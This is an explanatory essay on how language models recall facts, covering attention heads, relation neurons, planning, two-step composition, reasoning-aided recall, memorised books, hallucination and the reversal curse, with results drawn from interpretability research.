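A real mixed head in layer 22 of Pythia works in a similar way on the Jordan prompt. From the name, it adds 0.40 to "basketball", more than to any other token. From the relation, it adds 1.03 to "basketball" but 1.08 to "games". In total, "basketball" comes first with 1.43 and "games" second with 1.35.

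Some wrong answers also rank high in the output. When the prompt asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in, Pythia ranks "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. Belgium is a country but is unrelated to the tower, while Paris is closely connected with it but isn't a country.

Over all the prompts, and leaving out a few components that lower the right answer, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of its score, relation heads 24, mixed heads 27 and MLP layers 30. Their importance varied by relation. The next table shows what happened on the sport prompts when Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct contribution to the scores. (The probabilities are geometric averages, calculated from the losses they report.)

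| Group removed | Typical probability of the right sport |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Subject heads | 45% |
| Relation heads | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 5% |
| MLP layers | 2% |

Pure subject heads hardly matter here, so most of the information specific to the athlete probably comes through mixed heads. The boundary between the types is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers call a head a subject head if the name contributes more than ten times as much as the relation to the right answer's score, and a relation head if the relation contributes more than ten times as much as the name.

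This last step combines features, as the circle detector does. Two properties, "associated with Michael Jordan" and "is a sport", jointly determine one output. The model must use its weights to recall Jordan's attributes from his name and a list of sports from the word "sport", but adding the two sets of scores requires no further knowledge of Jordan.

### Two attributes of the same kind

Addition can select the wrong attribute when an entity has two of the same kind. Michael Jordan, for example, was born in Brooklyn and became famous in Chicago. If a prompt ends "was born in the city of", a relation head that raises the scores of all cities would raise both. Unless something else favours Brooklyn, the model would answer with whichever city it associates more strongly with Jordan.

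The relation could solve this by changing what the heads take from the name, which is closer to how Geva and colleagues describe extraction. They treat the vector at the final position as a query that the later heads use to find the right attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found a head in layer 17 that attends more to the name when the prompt asks for a country or city. They found only a handful of such cases, but their prompts rarely needed this kind of selection, since most asked for something an entity has only one of, such as a sport or a continent.

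Larger models may also combine the two parts of the question earlier. In Pythia 6.9B, one head gave the right sport for each athlete while attending only to the relation. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier heads had already copied information about the athlete to the word "sport". When they blocked attention from the relation to the name, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete.

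Some questions include a date as well as a name and a relation. Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls in the 1990s and for the Washington Wizards from 2001, so the right team depends on the date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) used attention blocking to follow dates through a model and found two routes to the answer. The name's tokens attend to the date in earlier layers, and the final position attends to it directly in later ones. Blocking attention from the relation's words to the date had little effect. So if the date comes before the name, the vector at the name can already be adapted to part of the question.

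### Neurons for relations

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the entity. They searched the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023 that is somewhat newer than GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. They compared prompts about one relation with prompts about others and ranked neurons by how well their average activity distinguished the two. For each of 12 relations, they kept the top 3,000, which is fewer than 0.4 per cent of the roughly 836,000 they ranked in the smaller model. "Neuron" here also covers the entries of each MLP layer's output.

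They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts per relation about entities they hadn't used in the search. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, whereas silencing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The effect varied a lot between relations. Silencing only 50 neurons reduced accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent when the model had to say which constellation a star belongs to, but with 50,000 neurons silenced it still got about 20 per cent of people's occupations right.

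Most of the neurons were in the middle layers. Some served several relations. The sets for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 neurons, and silencing the neurons for one relation sometimes slightly improved the model's answers about another. The neurons also mattered when the researchers asked the same questions in other languages, although they had found them using only English.

The search may have picked up some neurons that respond to a type of entity instead of a relation. For example, a neuron that is active for company names would help to separate questions about chief executives from questions about people or stars. Liu and colleagues checked for this by identifying neurons for entity types in the same way. These overlapped considerably with the relation neurons for companies and landmarks, but most neurons belonged to only one of the two sets. The results therefore support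 the idea that models process the relation partly independently of the entity, as they would have to if relation heads and MLP layers raise the scores of all sports for every athlete.

### Which takes effect first

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) used activation patching at the final position, one layer at a time, to measure when the relation and the entity each begin to control the answer in four newer models. Suppose the model is completing "The capital of France is". If a vector copied from a prompt about the language of France changes the answer to "French", the vector has transferred the relation. If a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan changes it to "Tokyo", the vector has transferred the entity, or at least the answer that depends on it.

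The table shows the first layer at which each transfer worked more than 40 per cent of the time and continued to do so at the next layer tested. (Agarwal tested every other layer.)

| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect | Entity takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation came first in every model, but the size of the gap depended on the threshold. In Llama-3.2-3B, raising the threshold from 40 to 50 per cent shrank the gap from 12 layers to 4, though the order was the same at every threshold from 20 to 50 per cent.

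In the most informative test, Agarwal changed both the relation and the country by copying the vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into the one about the capital of France. At each model's best layer for transferring the relation, the model answered "French", or the equivalent in other such pairs, 79 to 86 per cent of the time. It gave the other prompt's answer, "Japanese", at most 11 per cent of the time, though that answer became dominant when the vector was copied at late layers. In the middle layers, the final position therefore contains something like "the language of", but little yet about which country.

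This timing matches the three-stage account in the order in which the relation and the entity reach the final position, and the test with France and Japan is more direct evidence than attention blocking. But the test doesn't settle how the model selects the attribute. The model would produce "French" if the relation changed what later heads extract from "France", but also if the relation raised the scores of all languages and subject heads then added France's attributes.

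It also doesn't test whether early layers fill the name's vector with attributes. Agarwal also copied the vector at the name itself from "Japan" to "France". This changed the answer 90 to 100 per cent of the time, from the earliest layers until roughly the point where the entity takes effect at the final position. But in the first layers this amounts to replacing one word with another, so it shows that the vector contains the country's identity without showing that the model has already looked up its capital.

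The prompts were short and the largest model had 8 billion weights, so the layer numbers won't carry over to the biggest commercial systems, where the order itself is also untested. Where the attributes come from may vary between models too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers are key to storing facts in GPT-type models, but that attention matters more in models based on Qwen. This is a little surprising, since Yona and colleagues found their clearest entity cells in the early MLP layers of a Qwen model. Those cells might identify the entity while attention heads supply many of its attributes, but neither study tested that.

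## How one recalled fact leads to a page of text

Each prompt in the last section specified one relation, such as the sport an athlete plays. "Write a biography of Michael Jordan" specifies none, yet the answer has to contain dozens of attributes in a sensible order. The model gets the missing relations from its own text. Each word it writes becomes part of the input it uses to produce the next word, and many of these words specify a relation, as "plays the sport of" did in the short prompts.

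### The first words of a biography

Suppose the answer begins "Michael Jordan (born February 17, 1963) is an American former professional basketball player", and each word is one token. The model can produce the first two words without any stored facts about Jordan, because biographies usually open with a name and it can copy this one from the prompt. In a biography, an opening bracket is likely after the name, and "born" is likely after the bracket.

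Once the model has produced "born", the text ends "Michael Jordan (born", and the model has to recall one attribute, his birth date. It can do this in the way described in the last section, which produces "February". In the next run the text ends "(born February", so only 29 numbers fit, and the model has to find the one that goes with Jordan. After "17" it needs a year. Each run combines the same name with a different ending, so each is a separate lookup with a new key.

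The order of lookups depends on what the model happens to write. If it had written the date in the British style, it would have needed the day first and then the month. If it had written "was born in" instead of opening a bracket, it would have needed Brooklyn. Two answers to the same prompt can therefore give the same facts in a different order, or leave out different ones.

Some words that seem purely grammatical also depend on facts. "Is" would be "was" if Jordan were dead, and "former" is right only because he has retired. Once the text reads "an American former professional", predicting the next word is almost the same task as completing "plays the sport of", and the model produces "basketball".

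This walk-through is a reconstruction that combines mechanisms researchers have mostly tested on single sentences. A real model may take shortcuts, such as storing a famous person's full date of birth as one phrase.

### Writing "an" before "American"

The phrase "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". "An" is right only because "accountant" starts with a vowel, and the model has to choose it before writing "accountant". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences like this. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always chose "a".

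Features for "accountant" were already active before the larger models wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", raising the features to five times their normal strength corrected many of the errors. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so the accountant features must work partly through others that favour "an".

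Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for calling this planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and it must also cause the model to write something earlier that leads up to the word. Recall alone doesn't meet the second condition. In "The capital of Texas is", a model may represent Austin as early as "Texas", but "is" would come next whatever the capital was. Likewise, the vector at "Jordan" contains basketball well before the model writes the word, but that doesn't by itself mean the model planned the opening of the biography.

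Rhyme requires the model to look further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet, and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this couplet to distinguish two strategies. A model that improvises looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, while a model that plans picks the rhyme first and writes towards it.

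Claude seems to have planned this line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and the "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like" in the middle of it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote towards "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method missed some features.

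Most open models don't seem to do this. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families in sizes up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well. But replacing the vector there with one from a poem with a different rhyme redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63 per cent of samples. The other models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

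*What's the plan?* (2026) reports changing a rhyme for "brick" to "core" in Gemma2 9B by adding a vector at the line break with a multiplier of 400. An intervention this strong shows that the line break can influence the rhyme, but the model might normally get the rhyme from somewhere else.

There is less evidence of planning in ordinary prose. When Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the word eight tokens ahead in general text, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. A probe for exact words could miss a looser plan, such as "the next paragraph is about his time in Chicago". Hanna and Ameisen discuss earlier work that tried to decode the topic of a coming paragraph from the activations just before it, but they object that a model does not necessarily use all the information that can be decoded from its activations. I would guess that a biography's order comes mostly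 from each sentence making certain next sentences likely.

### Two facts in one run

The model has to recall two facts in sequence to produce some words. If a biography is about to name the coach of the team that drafted Jordan, and the text hasn't named the team yet, the model has to recall the team and then its coach in the same forward pass that produces the first token of the coach's name.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a simpler example, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". They built a replacement model that replaces the neurons of the MLP layers with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the neurons. For each prompt, it keeps the original attention patterns and adds a correction for the features' errors. An attribution graph then shows which features raise the activity of which others, leading to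 the answer.

In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that favour the names of capitals. Together these features produce "Austin". Another path leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through Texas, so the model seems to use both paths at once.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that favour capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, the researchers took the California features from a prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer,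 so the second step must work from whichever state is active. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

One prompt shows that a model can chain facts in this way, but not how often it does. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used 18 kinds of two-step task. They write each one as

*y* = *g*(*f*(*x*))

where, for example, *x* is a book, *f* gives its author and *g* gives the author's year of birth. The model sees ten examples of books paired with years and then has to give the year for a new book.

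Models often failed the two-step question even when they could answer each step separately. The table shows the failure rates, which combine four kinds of task: two factual, one arithmetic, and one finding a word's opposite in Spanish.

| Model | Failures despite knowing both steps |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 74% |
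| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (writes out reasoning first) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (writes out reasoning first) | 18% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Among Meta's Llama models trained to follow instructions, the one with 405 billion weights did no better than the one with 70 billion, so size alone had stopped helping at the top of that range.

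To see how Llama 3 3B reached its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the unembedding to the vectors in each layer and looked for the middle step. When the model had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish word, but when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared. They scored each example by the middle step's best rank, with 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on. In 82 per cent of examples the score was either at least ½ or below 0.1, so the model usually either computed the middle step clearly or showed almost no trace of it.

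A model can answer the two-step question in a single step, without recalling the director, if its weights link the film's title directly to the year. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that direct answers were more common in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's token vector gives a good approximation of the answer's direction. The quality of this approximation accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation between tasks in how common direct answers were. The model's accuracy was only weakly related to the route it took.

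The unembedding can't decode everything a vector contains, so it may have missed a middle step. But a second decoding method and a set of interventions gave similar results. The prompts may also have favoured the direct route, since they showed only titles and years and didn't mention a director.

### Why the second step can fail

According to the review of earlier work in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models often retrieve the middle entity correctly but fail to use it in higher layers. One likely reason is that results only move upwards through the layers within a run. If a model found Texas in layer 20 but the weights that link Texas to Austin were in layer 10, it would find Texas too late to look up Austin, even though it has both facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick mention a remedy proposed by Biran and colleagues, backpatching, which copies a vector from a later layer into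 an earlier one so that the lower layers can process it again.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested the problem with synthetic facts. A standard transformer could answer almost none of the two-step questions whose middle entity had not appeared in any two-step training example. They then built Baton, a family of models that run through their layers twice and pass the middle entity to the second round as a token's vector. Two of the three versions answered almost all such questions when trained on the final answer alone. With training on every token, which is how language models normally learn, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model could still recall both facts.

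Recall may not be the only difficulty. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested transformers on prompts that contained all the necessary facts, in seven short sentences about people's birth years. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored only about 50 per cent, while guessing would score 33 per cent.

### Writing the middle step down

A model can get around the order of its layers by writing out an intermediate fact. If it writes that Dallas is in Texas, the word "Texas" enters the first layer on the next run, and every layer can use it. Baton does something similar internally. When a model writes a biography, it routinely states such facts anyway. Once the text says that the Chicago Bulls drafted Jordan in 1984, the model can name the team's coach in one step instead of two.

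Reasoning models write out steps like these before they answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that this helps even with simple questions that don't have several steps. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Users can switch reasoning on or off in these models, so the weights are the same in both conditions. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of two collections, and most of the questions ask for a single fact.

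The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted the questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning raised this number for every model in both collections, and sometimes nearly doubled it. Reasoning therefore brought out facts that the models rarely or never stated when answering directly. Complex questions didn't benefit more than simple ones, although few questions were labelled complex.

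At least two explanations are possible. The reasoning might contain useful facts, or it might just give the model more computation before it answers. To distinguish between them, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows how often the model's first answer was right.

| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
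|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler of the same length | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, so the comparison is rough, but filler seems to account for most of the gain on a single attempt. Some of this may come from being in reasoning mode, since the model may have had more training in that mode. Length also matters, because a single "Let me think." helped less than the long version. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens and then made them worse.

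Filler gives the model more positions at which to process the question, and attention heads at the final position can read from all of them. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that extra tokens also get around the depth limit of a single run, but that can be true only of words the model chooses itself. Filler is fixed, so it can't carry a result from an upper layer back to the bottom. It could help a model find one fact, but it doesn't let the model write down Texas and use it as input for the next step.

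The facts in the reasoning also helped on their own. The researchers extracted the facts Gemini had mentioned, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. These facts worked considerably better than filler of similar length. When the researchers instead put the facts in place of the reasoning, the results on EntityQuestions matched those with full reasoning and took much less computation.

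When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini answered wrongly without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed all ten kings and answered correctly. It also answered correctly with a list that left out the tenth king, but with filler of similar length it named the seventh. This example is less simple than a birthplace question because the list also helps with counting. But it fits the account of keys and values, since each name gives the model another cue for the same dynasty.

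The intermediate facts can also be wrong, because the model recalls them from the same weights. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41 per cent of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26 per cent when at least one was wrong. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

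Models don't always use reasoning well for recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step improved its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of questions, but didn't help with mathematics. The paper reports that further training can teach models to reason better about their stored knowledge. Training can also improve access to stored facts without written reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on one-step questions that the model must answer without intermediate steps, and attributes the gains mainly to better recall.

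### Whole books from a few words

A biography can state its facts in many ways, but when a model reproduces a text verbatim, only one next word is right at each step. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how far 14 models could do this with 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training.

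They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

*p* = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so each correct token becomes part of the prompt for the next. The product shrinks quickly, and *p* is only 0.5 per cent if each token has a probability of 90 per cent. At 99 per cent per token, it is about 61 per cent. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token.

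They repeated this every ten characters through each book and calculated the share of the text that lies in at least one extracted continuation. The next table gives this share for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, at thresholds stricter than 0.1 per cent.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, *p* ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, *p* ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* ≥ 1% |
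|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 43% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Most books were more like *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Popular books tended to score higher, perhaps because other websites repeat passages from them. Models of similar size also differed a lot. The researchers could extract about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4 per cent from DeepSeek V1 67B and 6 per cent from Qwen 2.5 72B. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen haven't disclosed whether they trained on Books3.

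To test whether a good model could guess the next 50 tokens without having memorised them, the researchers used books published after Llama's training. In one of them, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of even 10⁻¹³ per cent. The threshold of 0.1 per cent is therefore very cautious, and a passage that passes it is almost certainly in the weights.

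A short prompt can fail to bring out text that is stored in a model's weights. With Llama 3.1 70B, extraction from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when the prompt contained 800 tokens of the book instead of 50.

These tests start each passage with real text from the book. To test whether a model could continue from its own output, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", which is six tokens. The model generated 50 tokens at a time with a context of at most 3,000 tokens, so it was soon working entirely from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped.

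They also used beam search, which follows several likely continuations (here eight) and keeps the most probable, instead of picking each token at random. With random picks, even a model that chose the right token 99.9 per cent of the time would have less than one chance in 10⁴³ of producing 100,000 tokens without an error. The copy contained small errors, mostly in formatting, but the model continued correctly after them, presumably because the thousands of correct tokens still in its context were enough to identify the place in the book.

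### Which parts are recalled and which are composed

If Jordan were replaced with an invented player, the model could still compose the general patterns of a biography, but it would have no stored date of birth to recall. The table sorts some parts of a typical biography by this test.

| Part of the text | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" in the first line | Copied from the prompt |
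| "(born", "professional", the order of paragraphs | Composed from patterns of the genre |
| "February 17, 1963", "basketball" | Recalled with the name as key |
| "an" before "American" | Composed from grammar and a recalled nationality |
| A famous quotation | Recalled word for word |
| "Chicago Bulls" in the third paragraph | Recalled again, or copied from the first |
| His age when he won his first title | Recalled as a fact, or calculated from two dates |

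The last row is hard to classify because the model could produce the same words in two ways. Lindsey and colleagues studied a similar case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and the correct year was 1995. The model could work out the year by adding 36, which was in the text, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. It had to get the founding date from its weights.

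The attribution graph contained features related to the journal's founding date, along with five that the model also uses for sums such as 36 + 59. One of these works like an entry in an addition table, giving a number ending in 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model had worked out the year from a number in the text, a recalled fact about the journal and a memorised piece of arithmetic. It could work out Jordan's age at his first title in a similar way, by recalling 1963 and 1991 and subtracting.

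## What happens when recall fails

A correct answer about Michael Jordan's sport reveals little about how a model produced it, because almost any system trained on enough text would get it right. Errors are more informative, because combination and recall should fail in different cases. A network that works out its answer from general features, as the circle detector does, should handle new cases made of familiar parts. One that recalls its answer should fail whenever training has not stored the association, and may also fail when the association is in the weights but the prompt doesn't supply the right key.

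### Names the model does not know

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which uses a name the model didn't recognise. Without its chat format, the model completed it with "Pickleball" and then described the game. When a user in a chat asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

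"Pickleball" is the right kind of answer, as expected from the addition of scores described earlier. The question still raises the scores of sports in general, but the name has no stored association that would raise one sport above the others.

To apologise instead of guessing, the model needs some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. Then they used sparse autoencoders to find features that are active at the last token of the name for one group and not for the other. The score for a known-name feature is

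separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and for an unknown-name feature the two shares change places.

The best features worked for all four types of entity, and they came from the middle layers. In the smaller model, one feature is active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another is active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Every word in the last two titles is ordinary, so the feature can't simply be measuring how unusual the parts are. It depends on whether the model has stored anything about the whole. (The match may not have to be this exact in every model, since the entity cells in Qwen tolerated most misspellings of "Barack Obama".)

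Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features in the chat version of the smaller model while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the unknown-name direction to the residual stream, the model refused almost every time. Adding the known-name direction made it refuse slightly less often, and in one example it invented facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, so these results show what the directions can do, but not necessarily what they normally do. A third experiment is better evidence of their normal role. They altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

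The unknown-name direction also interferes with recall. In Gemma, the attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less even to a known name.

### A familiar name without the fact

In Claude, refusal seems to be the default. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format itself activates. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. If the name is Michael Jordan, features related to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group so the model can answer "basketball".

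Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it refuse to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

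A model that decides whether to refuse based on whether it recognizes a name can answer wrongly when it recognizes the name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, it said it could not name one with confidence. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy but not for Batson, and strongly suppressing them made the model refuse to answer about Karpathy too.

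Recall explains this error well, because recognising a name and recalling a fact about the person are separate steps, and the first can succeed when the second fails. The wrong answer is also a plausible combination of two facts the model did recall, that Karpathy works on deep learning and that this is a famous deep learning paper.

Models may also contain some sign that the second step has failed. In the chat version of an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion weights, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature associated with undisclosed or uncertain information. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, the feature was more active just before the wrong answer about 73 per cent of the time. The model had not refused in any of these cases, so the signal did not prevent the errors.

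### Facts that cannot be inferred

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues call such a fact arbitrary. In their analysis, the right answer is a random draw, independent of all other answers, so recalling it is another case of pure memorisation.

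A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate how often a model will face such a question without a stored answer. Suppose someone reads 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. A statement picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of being the only one about that person, so that the person would be new to someone who had read only the other 999. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 20 per cent chance of being about someone new.

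Before chat training, a model imitates the text it has learned from, and text that mentions a birthday usually gives a date. The model will thus give dates for unfamiliar people too, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *N* is the number of statements in training, *s* is the share of them that concern a person who appears only once, and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. With 100 million statements, an *s* of 20 per cent and a *δ* near zero, the model must get at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorised them. Their number serves to estimate how many facts it has never seen.

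This result applies to any method of learning, so it doesn't explain how transformers store facts, but it does show that better reasoning cannot replace a missing arbitrary fact. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which DeepSeek-V3 got wrong in ten out of ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Extra computation could correct the error because the same procedure works for any word, whereas no such procedure exists for working out a person's birthday.

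Chat models can avoid the limit by declining to answer. A system that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything, though its *δ* is large. But developers also want high scores on standard tests, and nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so models can score higher by guessing.

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), points out that there is no similar statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear repeatedly, such as references to books and articles. A famous paper's authors surely appear many times in the training text, so Claude's mistake about Karpathy needs another explanation. The features that marked him as known are a plausible one.

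### Associations that work in one direction

A model can also fail on a fact that was in its training data many times. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on short statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 people the name came first, and for another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A third set of 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The results for the largest version of GPT-3 were as follows:

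| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50 per cent is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

The reverse questions didn't make the right name any more likely than a random one. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random name from the same set. The pattern also held for smaller models, for Meta's Llama-7b and with a much larger set of training examples. Berglund and colleagues also cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models trained from scratch on synthetic data completely failed to reverse facts, so further training of a finished model isn't the cause.

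Models don't have this problem when the statement is in the prompt, so the failure affects only facts they have to recall from their weights.

Key-value storage predicts this asymmetry. In the linear associative memory, one could recover the key by multiplying the value by the transposed matrix, but a language model never does this because its layers only run forwards. A reverse question provides "director of 'A Journey Through Time'" as the key, and training has stored nothing under that key. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards predicting the second part of a sentence from the first but never the reverse.

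A model that worked out answers by applying general rules to stored facts would be expected to give a different result, since "If A is B, then B is A" is a very general rule and the third set of facts gave the model examples of it. The experiment is evidence against such a rule for stored facts. It doesn't rule out describing the lookup as pattern detection, because a detector that produces a film title in response to "Daphne" and "Barrington" also works in only one direction.

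Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 per cent of requests about 1,000 celebrities, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. It named the child only 33 per cent of the time when asked about the same pairs in reverse, even with ten attempts. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because the pairs include only parents the model had already named, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in its training data. Pfeiffer is also much less famous than her son, so the model may recall few facts of any kind from her name.

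### Attempts to reverse the curse

The reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because most facts are rare, according to Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They propose training on every text twice, once normally and once with the order reversed but names and similar phrases left intact. The reversed copy supplies the missing association, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

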